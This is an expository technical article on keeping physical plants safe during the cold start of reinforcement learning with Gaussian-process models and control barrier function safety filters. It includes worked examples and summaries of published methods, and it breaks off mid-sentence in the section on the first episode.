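# Cold-start safety in reinforcement learning control with Gaussian-process models

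## What is a cold start in learned control?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. When engineers apply it to a robot arm, a car or a drone, the trials can damage equipment and hurt people. This risk is greatest during a *cold start*, the period in which a controller acts before its policy (the rule that chooses its actions) and its model have learned anything useful about the system it controls. Control engineers call that system, real or simulated, the *plant*. Many methods for keeping a plant safe during a cold start use a *Gaussian process* (GP), a regression model that gives a predicted value and a standard deviation for every input. The standard deviation indicates how far the prediction may be off, and a controller can use it to set a safety margin. Before there are any data, however, that margin depends entirely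 on settings that someone chose.

### Reinforcement learning on a plant

An RL controller works in a loop. At each time step it reads the plant's *state* $s_t$, which for a motor-driven pendulum consists of the angle and the angular velocity. It applies an *action* $a_t$, here the motor's torque, and receives a *reward* $r_t$, a number that the designer has defined so that good behaviour scores high. The *policy* $\pi$ maps the state to an action. An *episode* is one run of the task, from a starting state to a time limit or a failure. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected discounted return

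$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) presents RL-CBF, an early design that pairs an RL policy with a GP model and a safety mechanism. GPs had already been used in safe learning control for several years. The paper tests RL-CBF on two simulated plants, one of which is a pendulum that must stay within one radian of upright. The reward depends on the squares of the angle, the angular velocity and the torque, with no separate term for crossing the one-radian limit, so a learner trained on reward alone may cross it many times before it finds a good policy.

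In most current systems the policy is a neural network. Before training, its weights are usually random, so the torque it outputs at a given angle has no connection with the reward and may push the pendulum towards upright or away from it. Policy-gradient methods, the family that Cheng and colleagues used, estimate from recorded trajectories how a change in the weights would change the return, so they need a batch of experience before they can improve the policy. In RL-CBF that batch is a complete episode. A safety mechanism corrects the initial policy's actions throughout the episode, and the policy and the GP update only after it ends. During one early trial the pendulum went to the edge of the permitted region and stayed there, because the policy was poor and the safety mechanism made only the smallest correction that would keep the pendulum inside. The final policy's actions needed no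 correction.

### Learning the unknown part of the dynamics

The *dynamics* of a plant are the rule by which its state and the action determine its next state. Engineers usually have an approximate version, the *nominal model*, derived from physics. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, a review of the field, give the example of a robot arm: its equations of motion leave out contact with the surroundings, may contain wrong moments of inertia, and drift out of date as the mechanism wears. A common remedy is to keep the nominal model and learn only the remainder. Cheng and colleagues write the dynamics as

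$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t)+g(s_t)\,a_t+d(s_t).$$

Here $f$ is the nominal next state without any action, $g$ is the nominal effect of the action, and $d$ is the unknown part. After each step, the controller can subtract the nominal model's prediction from the observed next state, $\hat d(s_t)=s_{t+1}-f(s_t)-g(s_t)a_t$, to get one measurement of $d$ at $s_t$.

The unknown part can be large. The simulated pendulum has mass and length 1, while the nominal model assumes 1.4 for both. The effect of torque on angular velocity is proportional to $3/(ml^2)$, where $m$ is the mass and $l$ is the length. This value is 3 for the simulated pendulum and about 1.09 for the nominal model, so the motor acts almost three times as strongly as the model predicts. The error also depends on the torque, so a function $d$ of the state alone cannot fully represent it. Two later designs therefore include the action among the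 GP's inputs. The method in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) can begin with a nominal model of zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines an RL policy with a simple controller that takes over when needed.

A GP is a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on Gaussian processes, define it as a collection of random variables of which any finite subset is jointly Gaussian. For the pendulum, the variables are the values of $d$ at different states. The *kernel* $k(s,s')$ is the covariance between $d(s)$ and $d(s')$, and so determines how much a measurement at one state reveals about another. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

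$$k(s,s')=\sigma_f^2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

Its settings are the *signal variance* $\sigma_f^2$, which is the typical squared size of $d$, and the *length scale* $\ell$, which is roughly the distance over which $d$ can change appreciably. The *noise variance* $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the error in each measurement. These three numbers are called the *hyperparameters*.

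Suppose the controller has made $n$ measurements at states $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and has stacked them in a column vector $y$. At any state $s_*$ the GP's prediction has the mean and variance

$$\mu_d(s_*)=k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y,$$

$$\sigma_d^2(s_*)=k(s_*,s_*)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_*.$$

Here $K$ is the $n\times n$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $k(s_i,s_j)$, $k_*$ is the column vector of the values $k(s_i,s_*)$, $I$ is the $n\times n$ identity matrix, and $\top$ denotes the transpose. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its value before any data, $k(s_*,s_*)$, minus the reduction due to the measurements, which is the second term. If the state has several components, each usually has its own GP.

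The controller uses these two quantities to form a *confidence band*, $\mu_d(s_*)\pm\beta\,\sigma_d(s_*)$, where $\beta$ sets the confidence level. Cheng and colleagues give $\beta=2$ for 95%. The band's reliability depends on the GP's assumptions. A GP is *calibrated* if how often the true function lies inside the band matches the stated confidence level.

With no data, the GP's mean is zero and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(s_*,s_*)}$, which equals $\sigma_f$ everywhere for the squared-exponential kernel. The band then runs from $-2\sigma_f$ to $2\sigma_f$ at every state, as wide near upright as near the limit, and contains no information about the real plant. A mean of zero amounts to trusting the nominal model as it stands. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a band of the same kind, which extends $B\sqrt{k(z,z)}$ on either side of the prior mean. Here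 $z$ is the GP's input and $B$ is an assumed bound on the size and roughness of the unknown function relative to the kernel.

### What the hyperparameters do to the band

Before the first measurement, the width of the band at any single state depends only on the signal variance. Once a measurement arrives, the noise variance also has an effect, and the length scale quickly becomes important. Suppose there is one measurement, with $\sigma_f=1$ and $\sigma_n=0.1$. At a distance $r$ from it, the variance formula reduces to $1-\exp(-r^2/\ell^2)/1.01$. One unit away, the standard deviation is still essentially 1.00 if the length scale is 0.3, but the same measurement reduces it to 0.80 if the length scale is 1 and to 0.34 if the length scale is 3.

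The table shows the effect of each hyperparameter when the other two stay fixed.

| Hyperparameter | Set too small | Set too large |
|---|---|---|
| Signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ | Band too narrow from the first step and wherever data are sparse; the true $d$ may lie outside it | Band too wide wherever data are sparse; few actions appear safe |
| Length scale $\ell$ | Band narrows only right beside a measurement and widens again quickly | Each measurement narrows the band far away, even at states where $d$ is quite different |
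| Noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ | Band nearly closes at each measurement, and the mean follows the noise | Band narrows slowly, and the mean stays near zero despite the data |

A band that is too wide reduces performance and may leave the controller without an acceptable action. This is less dangerous than making the band too narrow, which allows unsafe actions to be treated as acceptable. Setting the signal variance or noise variance too small, or the length scale too long, makes the band too narrow.

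In practice the settings rarely go wrong one at a time, because fitting adjusts some to compensate for errors in others. Rasmussen and Williams illustrate this with artificial data from a GP with length scale 1, signal standard deviation 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1. When they fixed the length scale at 0.3 and refitted the other settings, the noise estimate dropped to 0.00005, so the function had to swing sharply to match a small difference between two neighbouring points. When they fixed the length scale at 3, the noise estimate rose to 0.89 and the model treated most of the real variation as noise.

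They also point out that the variance depends on where the measurements lie and not on their values. Suppose the first measurement in a cold start falls far outside the band. The mean shifts towards it, but the band narrows exactly as much as it would have after an unsurprising measurement. The measurement is evidence that the band was too narrow, but the band does not widen unless somebody refits the hyperparameters or raises the multiplier $\beta$.

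### What can be uninformed at the start

The policy, the dynamics model and the kernel's hyperparameters can each be uninformed, but not necessarily all at once. In RL-CBF the policy is untrained and the GP is empty, but the controller has a nominal model whose parameters are off by 40%. Capone and colleagues do the opposite in their cruise-control simulation, where the dynamics model is zero but the nominal controller is a hand-written rule that accelerates or brakes in proportion to the gap between the car's speed and a target of 24. Goodall and Belardinelli train a neural-network policy and a GP, but assume a linear *backup controller* that already keeps the plant safe when it starts from a certain set of states. Their simulations still had temporary safety violations early in training, which they attribute to imperfect calibration of the GP.

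Even a few measurements can affect how a controller performs at the start of learning. *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (2022) compared two GP-based controllers in simulation, one that started with no data and one that started with five points picked at random from earlier simulations. The results of the controller with no data varied much more at the very beginning. By the end of learning, the two controllers had 57% and 64% fewer unsafe episodes than the same algorithm without a GP, so the five points mattered mainly at the start.

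As for the hyperparameters, people use the phrase "randomly initialised kernel" for two different situations. The kernel may be *guessed*: somebody draws the signal variance, the length scale and the noise variance at random, or leaves them at a software default, and the plant has no influence on them. Or the kernel may be *fitted* to a few randomly collected points. Fitting usually means choosing the hyperparameters that maximise the log marginal likelihood, the log-probability that the GP assigned to the measurements in advance:

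$$\log p(y)=-\tfrac12\,y^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log\lvert K+\sigma_n^2I\rvert-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

The first term measures how well the covariances fit the data, and the second penalises models flexible enough to fit almost any data.

Scampicchio and colleagues describe fitting the hyperparameters to a subset of the data as the typical practice. Capone and colleagues do this with ten data points at the start of each simulation, which they use for nothing else. In their introduction, they describe the experiments as having "no prior measurements". That is accurate for the GP's predictions, which start from an empty data set, but not for its kernel. The GP therefore starts with more information than it would with a guessed kernel, and their results are evidence only about cold starts with a fitted kernel.

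Still, fitting to very few points can leave the guess largely unchanged. The marginal likelihood may have several local optima, and Scampicchio and colleagues warn that gradient-based fitting can give unreliable results that depend on the starting values. A random starting value can therefore still affect the fitted model.

The data may also be unable to determine the signal variance. If the measurements lie much further apart than the length scale, the off-diagonal entries of $K$ are close to zero and $K+\sigma_n^2I$ is approximately $(\sigma_f^2+\sigma_n^2)I$. The likelihood then depends on the sum of the signal and noise variances, not on each separately. If the sum is 1, signal standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 fit the data equally well, but at an unvisited state the first gives a band of ±2 and the second a band of ±0.2.

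### What "safe" can mean

Let $C$ be the *safe set*, the set of states that the plant must never leave. Authors can mean stronger or weaker claims when they call a controller safe with respect to $C$.

The weakest is *safe on average*. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes constraints that keep the sum or mean of some cost within a limit, such as the energy an electric car uses before it reaches a charging station. If the cost is 1 for every step outside $C$ and 0 otherwise, the constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps per run. Good runs can then offset bad ones. With a limit of one unsafe step, a controller passes if it stays inside $C$ for 99 runs and spends 100 steps outside it in the hundredth. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also covers a stricter version, in which the total cost of a run must stay under the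 limit with probability one. Good runs can no longer offset bad ones, but a limit above zero still permits some cost in every run.

A controller is *safe at each step with a stated probability* if $P(s_t\in C)\ge 1-\epsilon_t$ for every step $t$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the tolerated chance of failure at that step. It is *safe over a whole run with a stated probability* if

$$P(s_t\in C\ \text{ for all } t=0,\dots,T)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon .$$

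This last claim is usually the one that matters for a plant that a single failure could destroy. Goodall and Belardinelli call a policy *$\epsilon$-safe* if it meets this claim from every permitted starting state.

The chance of at least one failure during a run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, a rule known as the union bound. In a simulation of a hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli set the tolerance for failure to 0.0001 per step. Over 1,000 steps that sums to 0.1, so a run has at least a 90% chance of no failures. With a tolerance of 1% per step, the sum is 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. If each step had a 1% chance of failure and the failures were independent, only about one run in 23,000 would have none.

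A constraint on average safety translates less directly into a guarantee for the whole run. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) considers the probability of being safe, averaged over the steps of a run, and notes that a high average is necessary for whole-run safety but not sufficient. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains a whole-run guarantee by assigning a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe step, and requiring the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, that total is the expected number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, so the requirement limits the chance of any failure during the run to at most $\delta$. The condition is stricter than necessary. A controller that fails in one run out of 1,000, but then spends 50 steps outside the safe set, has 0.05 expected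 unsafe steps per run. It violates the condition at $\delta=0.01$ even though 99.9% of its runs are safe.

A GP adds another probability, because the guarantee holds only if the band contains the true dynamics. Goodall and Belardinelli state the two separately. Their policy is $\epsilon$-safe if the GP is calibrated, which they assume holds with probability $1-\delta$. Cheng and colleagues state that the plant stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$. It is safer to read this as a claim about each step, even though it sounds like one about the whole run. A band of two standard deviations gives 95% confidence at one state at a time, and a whole run needs the band to hold at every state the plant visits. Some bounds do hold at all states at once, but Scampicchio and colleagues observe that they typically depend on quantities that are unknown in practice.

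To make such a claim hold from the first step, most of these designs place a *safety filter* between the policy and the plant. The filter lets the policy's action through if the action passes a safety test, often based on a barrier function, which limits how fast the state may approach the edge of the safe set. Otherwise, the filter substitutes either the nearest action that passes, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022), or a backup controller's action.

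## What can go wrong before the controller has learned anything?

Without a safety filter, every action of an untrained policy reaches the plant, as in the baselines that Cheng and colleagues compared with RL-CBF. Designers can penalize violations, limit the average amount of violation, or train the policy in a model first, but all three methods need data that the controller does not yet have.

### Drifting out of the safe set

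Take a plant with a single state $x$, a safe set $[-1,1]$ and the dynamics $x_{t+1}=x_t+a_t$. It starts at the centre, and the policy draws each action uniformly from $[-0.1,0.1]$. Each action has mean zero and variance $0.2^2/12=1/300$. If $T$ is the first step at which the state is outside the safe set, then

$$\mathbb{E}[x_T^2]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[T]}{300}.$$

Since $x_T$ lies just beyond $1$ or $-1$, the expected exit time is about 300 steps, or slightly more because the last step overshoots. A controller that acts 50 times a second would take that many steps in about six seconds.

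Many plants are less forgiving. An inverted pendulum falls faster the further it leans, and $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+a_t$ has the same property. The variance $v_t$ of the state now follows $v_{t+1}=1.21\,v_t+1/300$, which gives

$$v_t=\frac{1.21^t-1}{63}.$$

The standard deviation reaches 1 when $1.21^t=64$, after about 22 steps.

Smaller exploratory actions help the first plant far more than the second. Halving their range raises the expected exit time to about 1,200 steps in the first plant, but only from 22 to 29 steps in the second. The plants also differ in whether the controller can recover after an exit. In the first, an action of $-0.1$ always moves a positive state back towards the centre. In the second, the same action at $x=1$ gives $1.1-0.1=1$, so the strongest correction available only holds the state in place. Beyond $x=1$, the state grows whatever the controller does.

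Independent random actions are also a fairly mild case, because they partly cancel out. An untrained neural network may instead push in the same direction across neighbouring states. A constant action of 0.1 brings the first plant to its boundary in 10 steps and takes the second past its boundary in 8.

### Learning from violations

A penalty subtracted from the reward to deter the plant from leaving the safe set affects a policy-gradient update only if at least one run in the batch contains a violation. Suppose one run in 50 contains a violation, and the learner updates its policy after every ten runs. Then 82% of its batches contain no violation, and even a very large penalty has no effect on those updates.

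Constrained methods replace the fixed penalty with a limit $c_{\max}$ on the expected total cost per run, $J_C(\pi)$, so they aim only for safety on average. A common choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that keeps each update small, combined with a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda\ge 0$. The policy maximises $J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-c_{\max})$, and after each batch the multiplier changes to

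$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-c_{\max})\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier is in effect a penalty that adjusts itself, but it rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that such methods do not guarantee zero violations while the multiplier is adapting. Starting with a large multiplier is no cure. It can make the policy too timid to learn, and it still multiplies a cost gradient that the learner must estimate from recorded violations.

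Constrained policy optimization (CPO) builds the limit into each update. It chooses the change $\Delta\theta$ in the policy's parameters by solving

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ g_R^{\top}\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C+g_C^{\top}\Delta\theta\le c_{\max},\quad \tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}H\Delta\theta\le\kappa.$$

Here $g_R$ and $g_C$ are estimates of how the return and the cost change with the parameters. The last condition limits how much the policy changes, as measured by the matrix $H$, so that the step stays small enough for those estimates to be useful. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), an update can in theory overshoot the limit only by a second-order error term. But an untrained policy may start so far above the limit that no step of the permitted size satisfies the cost condition. The estimates also come from runs of the current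 policy, including runs that violate the limit.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports how often several constrained methods exceeded their cost limit in nine simulated tasks. In five of them, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for going too fast. In the other four, it must reach targets without entering hazardous areas. Each method had five runs per task, and each run lasted 10 million steps, divided into 500 epochs of 20,000. An epoch violated the limit if its average cost per episode exceeded 25. The table shows the results for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

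| Task | Epochs in violation | Mean epochs to recover | Cost over the last 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 112 | 7.1 | 22.0 |
| PointButton | 83 | 5.1 | 24.1 |
| CarGoal | 141 | 7.2 | 26.8 |
| CarButton | 214 | 11.8 | 25.8 |
| Ant | 122 | 14.0 | 24.3 |
| Humanoid | 140 | 9.7 | 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 110 | 26.3 | 24.6 |
| Hopper | 83 | 20.7 | 22.6 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 8.7 | 30.5 |

On most tasks the final cost is close to the limit or below it, but it does not reflect the long history of violations before that point. The multiplier started at 0.001 and changed once per epoch, so the first correction came after 20,000 steps. CPO was not reliably within the limit even at the end. Its cost over the last 100 epochs was 33.3 on CarButton and between 26.9 and 28.1 on Hopper, CarGoal and PointGoal.

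The counts must refer to epochs, not separate incidents, since 110 incidents of 26 epochs each would not fit into HalfCheetah's 500 epochs. Swimmer's low count is hard to reconcile with its final cost. More importantly, Belouadah and colleagues define a related measure, violation frequency, over the period after the first 30% of training. If the counts use the same window, they exclude the cold start.

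A second simulation study, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), does include the early period, because it averages the excess cost over the whole of training. It covered eight tasks, with ten runs per task and 500 million steps per run. When a humanoid robot had to walk under a speed limit, three of the four constrained methods exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four met it at the end. One of the three, a penalty method called P3O, exceeded it by more than 100% on average. All four methods also exceeded the limit noticeably on two navigation tasks, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to the agent having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. On two other tasks no method ever exceeded the limit, but even unconstrained PPO finished within it on those tasks.

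These figures are averages, so they do not show how many times a robot hit something. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) counts violations for a simulated car that had to stay inside a wall and, in one of two tasks, avoid pillars. It compares CPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm. The only deterrent for SAC was that a violation ended the episode and cut off further reward. Over five runs each, CPO had more violations than SAC on the task with pillars and fewer on the task without them. CPO learns more slowly and had not converged when the comparison ended. This would put it at a disadvantage in a comparison of final policies, but early violations matter more for a cold start.

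### Optimising a policy inside a wrong model

A controller with a dynamics model can try out policies in the model, where violations do no damage. But a policy can score well there either because it is good or because the model is wrong in its favour, and searching for a high score selects for both. If 100 policies have the same true return, and the model's estimates of their returns have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be too high by about 2.5 on average. With ten policies it will be too high by about 1.5, so a more thorough search leads to a larger overestimate. Similarly, searching for a low predicted risk leads to an underestimate of the risk.

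Even a policy that is optimal for the model can be dangerous on the plant. In the pendulum example, the motor acts about 2.74 times as strongly as the nominal model assumes. A simplified plant with the same error is $x_{t+1}=x_t+2.74\,a_t$, where the model has 1 in place of 2.74 and the action has no limit. In the model, $a_t=-x_t$ is the best policy because it returns the state to the centre in one step. On the plant, the same policy gives $x_{t+1}=-1.74\,x_t$. Starting from 0.1, the state oscillates with growing amplitude and leaves $[-1,1]$ at the fifth step, much sooner than it would under random actions.

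Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, expect a GP to reduce this problem, because its standard deviation should be high where its predictions are wrong. A planner can then avoid policies that depend on uncertain predictions. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add a multiple of the model's standard deviation to the cost of every step when they estimate how unsafe a policy is. Their method starts from a policy that is already safe, so it is not meant for a cold start.

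A penalty on the GP's predictive standard deviation would do very little at a cold start. A squared-exponential GP without data is equally uncertain everywhere, so a penalty with weight $w$ has the same discounted total, $w\sigma_f/(1-\gamma)$, for every policy and cannot steer the search away from any of them. The total starts to differ between policies only once there are data in some places and not in others.

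### Few data near the boundary

Those data lie where the plant has been. In the first example plant, a random policy that starts at the centre and runs until it leaves the safe set spends nearly a fifth of its steps within 0.1 of the centre, but only 1–2% within 0.1 of either boundary. The unstable plant collects even less data near the boundaries in each run, because at $x=0.9$ its own dynamics carry it outwards by 0.09 per step. Shorter runs may never get near the boundary, because after 20 random actions the standard deviation of the first plant's state is only 0.26.

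A GP can't make up for missing measurements near the boundary unless its length scale is long. With a length scale of 0.3, a measurement at $x=0.3$ barely changes the uncertainty band at $x=1$. Yet predictions matter most near the boundary. At the centre, the model can be wrong by 0.5 about the next state without harm, but at $x=0.95$ an error of 0.05 can determine whether the plant stays safe. The controller could collect the missing measurements by approaching the boundary, but it would have to do so with a poor model.

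### Checking a policy in the model before running it

Polymenakos and colleagues proposed a check that became known as Safe PILCO, after PILCO, an earlier method for training policies inside a GP model. The controller first interacts with the plant and fits a GP to the recorded changes of state. For each candidate policy it then predicts the state step by step, and approximates every predicted state by a Gaussian with matching mean and variance, a technique called *moment matching*. Each Gaussian gives a probability $q_t$ that the state is safe at step $t$, and the estimate for the whole run is

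$$Q=\prod_{t=1}^{T}q_t.$$

The policy runs on the plant only if $Q$ exceeds a threshold. Training maximises the predicted return plus $\xi Q$, where $\xi$ is a weight on safety. If a policy fails the check, the algorithm raises $\xi$ and trains again. If it passes by a wide margin, the algorithm lowers $\xi$ to allow better performance.

In a simulation of two cars approaching a junction, with a threshold of 0.9, this method had 30 collisions in 526 trials, or 5.7%. With a fixed penalty weight and no check, there were 614 collisions in 720 trials at a weight of 1, 32 at a weight of 10 and 81 at a weight of 20. The weight of 10 gave a slightly lower collision rate than the checked method. But someone would have had to find that weight first, and trying a weight of 1 on real cars would have caused many crashes.

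The safety check can't screen the actions that produce its first data. In a test with a simulated swimming robot, whose joints had to stay within certain angles, the GP began with ten episodes of random actions. The results leave out any violations in those episodes and report an average of one unsafe episode in the next ten. In a building-temperature simulation, the method had no violations, but it started with 72 hours of measurements.

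Running the check on an empty GP would not solve this. The GP models the change in state, so with no data it predicts a change of zero with standard deviation $\sigma_f$ whatever the action, and every policy gets the same $Q$. For a run of 20 steps from the centre of $[-1,1]$, $Q$ is above 0.999 if $\sigma_f=0.05$, so every policy passes, including the constant push that reaches the first plant's boundary in 10 steps. If $\sigma_f=0.5$, $Q$ falls to about 0.80 after two steps, and every policy fails.

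Moment matching introduces error even when the model is correct. Suppose a balanced pendulum is about to fall to either side, and the model correctly predicts that it will soon be at 1.2 or $-1.2$ radians with equal probability. Both angles are outside the one-radian limit, so failure is certain. Moment matching replaces this prediction with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, which is centred on upright and gives a 60% probability of being safe at that step. Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, acknowledge that the approximation can underestimate uncertainty and cause unsafe controllers to be accepted. They replace it with intervals that provably contain the GP's predicted state at each step with a chosen probability. The proof assumes that the plant's dynamics are a draw from the GP, which is false if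 the kernel is overconfident.

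## How can a safety filter limit unsafe actions from the first step?

Safe PILCO's check cannot distinguish between policies without data. A safety filter solves a smaller problem because it checks one action at a time, often only one step ahead. It also usually has a nominal model that roughly predicts where the action will take the plant, so even before the GP has any data, the filter can distinguish an action that pushes the plant towards the boundary from one that pushes it away.

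### The barrier condition

Let $h$ be a barrier function, so that $h(s)\ge 0$ exactly when $s$ is in the safe set $C$. In RL-CBF, Cheng and colleagues accept an action if the next state satisfies

$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0\le\eta\le 1.$$

Applying this $t$ times gives $h(s_t)\ge(1-\eta)^t h(s_0)$, so a plant that starts inside $C$ never leaves it. The parameter $\eta$ is the fraction of the remaining margin that the plant may use up in one step. With $\eta=1$ it may go straight to the boundary, and with $\eta=0$ the margin may never shrink. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version in which an increasing function $\alpha(h)$ replaces $\eta h$. This function must satisfy $\alpha(0)=0$ and $\alpha(r)\le r$, because a larger $\alpha$ would let $h$ become negative.

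Setting $\eta=1$ guarantees only that the next state is inside $C$, and a plant with momentum can be inside $C$ but already unable to stop before leaving it. Suppose a cart is 0.2 metres from a wall and its controller acts every 0.05 seconds. With $\eta=0.5$ the cart may cover 0.1 metres in this step and 0.05 metres in the next. A cart moving at this limit must slow from 2 to 1 metres per second in a single step, a deceleration of 20 metres per second squared, which is more than most vehicles' brakes can produce. With $\eta=0.1$ the permitted speeds are 0.4 and then 0.36 metres per second, and the deceleration is only 0.8 metres per second squared.

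For this reason, $h$ counts as a *control barrier function* only if every state in $C$ has at least one available action that satisfies the condition. Finding such a function is often the hardest part of the design. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, point out that a geometric limit, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle, does not always qualify. Cheng and colleagues assume a valid function is available but acknowledge that computing one is difficult.

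The action must also affect $h$ within one step, or the condition will allow every action or reject every action. This requirement often fails for robots with position limits, because a motor changes the acceleration first and the position only later. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions high-order barrier functions as the usual extension for such cases. RL-CBF's pendulum avoids the problem because the torque slightly changes the angle within the same step in its simulator.

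### Adding the GP's confidence band

The next state depends on the unknown part of the dynamics, $d$, so the filter cannot check the barrier condition directly. Cheng and colleagues use barrier functions of the form $h(s)=p^{\top}s+q$, where $p$ is a fixed vector and $q$ a fixed number. The pendulum needs two of them, $1-\theta$ and $1+\theta$, where $\theta$ is its angle, and each one adds its own condition. Substituting the dynamics gives

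$$h(s_{t+1})=p^{\top}\big(f(s_t)+g(s_t)a_t+d(s_t)\big)+q.$$

If every component of $d$ lies inside its confidence band, the smallest possible value of $p^{\top}d$ is $p^{\top}\mu_d-\beta\,|p|^{\top}\sigma_d$, where $|p|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $p$. The filter therefore requires

$$p^{\top}\big(f(s_t)+g(s_t)a_t+\mu_d(s_t)\big)+q-\beta\,|p|^{\top}\sigma_d(s_t)\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s_t).$$

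Any action that passes this test also satisfies the original condition, provided the band contains the true $d$. The term $\beta|p|^{\top}\sigma_d$ is a safety margin that grows with the GP's uncertainty.

This condition is linear in the action, which keeps the filter's calculation fast. A curved barrier function would generally make it nonlinear. For that case, *CBF-RL* (2025) uses the continuous-time version of the condition, which is linear in the action and approximates the original well when the time step is short, typically 0.01 seconds or less.

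### Choosing the nearest acceptable action

Let $a_t^{\text{RL}}$ be the action that the policy proposes and $u_t$ the filter's correction, so that the plant receives $a_t=a_t^{\text{RL}}+u_t$. At every step the filter solves

$$\min_{u_t,\ \varepsilon\ge 0}\ \lVert u_t\rVert^2+K\varepsilon$$

subject to the actuator limits $a_{\text{low}}\le a_t\le a_{\text{high}}$ and to the robust barrier condition with its right-hand side lowered by $\varepsilon$. An optimisation like this, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, is a *quadratic program*, and a computer can solve a small one within a control step.

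Ignoring the actuator limits for a moment, the solution has a simple formula. Write the barrier condition as $w^{\top}a_t\ge b$, where $w=g(s_t)^{\top}p$ is the effect of the action on $h$ and $b$ collects everything else. Then

$$u_t=\frac{\max\{0,\ b-w^{\top}a_t^{\text{RL}}\}}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

If the proposed action passes the safety check, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that lets the action pass. With a single motor, this amounts to capping the torque.

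The *slack variable* $\varepsilon$ keeps the program solvable when the actuators are too weak to meet the condition. Cheng and colleagues suggest a penalty $K$ as large as $10^{12}$. Schoellig and colleagues explain why the penalty is so large. In convex problems such as this one, a large enough linear penalty makes the optimiser use slack only if no available action meets the original condition.

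With slack, the plant may leave $C$, but under some conditions there is a limit to how far it can go. If the slack never exceeds $\varepsilon$, then $h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)h(s_t)-\varepsilon$. Adding $\varepsilon/\eta$ to both sides gives

$$h(s_{t+1})+\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\Big(h(s_t)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\Big),$$

which is the barrier condition for the function $h+\varepsilon/\eta$. The plant therefore stays in the larger set where $h(s)\ge-\varepsilon/\eta$. A slack of 0.05 allows an excursion of up to 0.1 if $\eta=0.5$ and up to 0.5 if $\eta=0.1$, so the cautious setting that helped the cart to brake also allows a larger excursion when the filter needs slack.

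The slack must stay below $\varepsilon$ throughout the enlarged set, including the part outside $C$, which can be impossible on an unstable plant. One example is the plant $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+a_t$, with actions limited to $\pm0.08$ and a boundary at 1. At the boundary the filter needs a slack of 0.02. If it never needed more than that, the formula with $\eta=0.5$ gives an upper limit of 1.04 on the state. But at 1.04 the filter needs a slack of 0.044, and even the strongest correction takes the state to 1.064, after which it keeps growing.

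Under RL-CBF's main theorem, the controller keeps the plant in $C$ with probability $1-\delta$, the confidence level of the GP's band, if it never needs slack, and in the enlarged set if the slack is bounded as described. The theorem also limits how much the expected return can fall from one policy to the next when the learner is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that restricts the size of each update. Cheng and colleagues ran a version that approximates the filter's earlier corrections with a neural network. This version may lose the guarantee on expected return, but it keeps the safety guarantee because the quadratic program still checks the final action.

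### The first episode

The theorem holds for the first episode too, but the GP is still empty then, because RL-CBF updates it only between episodes. With $\mu_d=0$ and $\sigma_d=\sigma_f$ for every component, the filter's condition becomes

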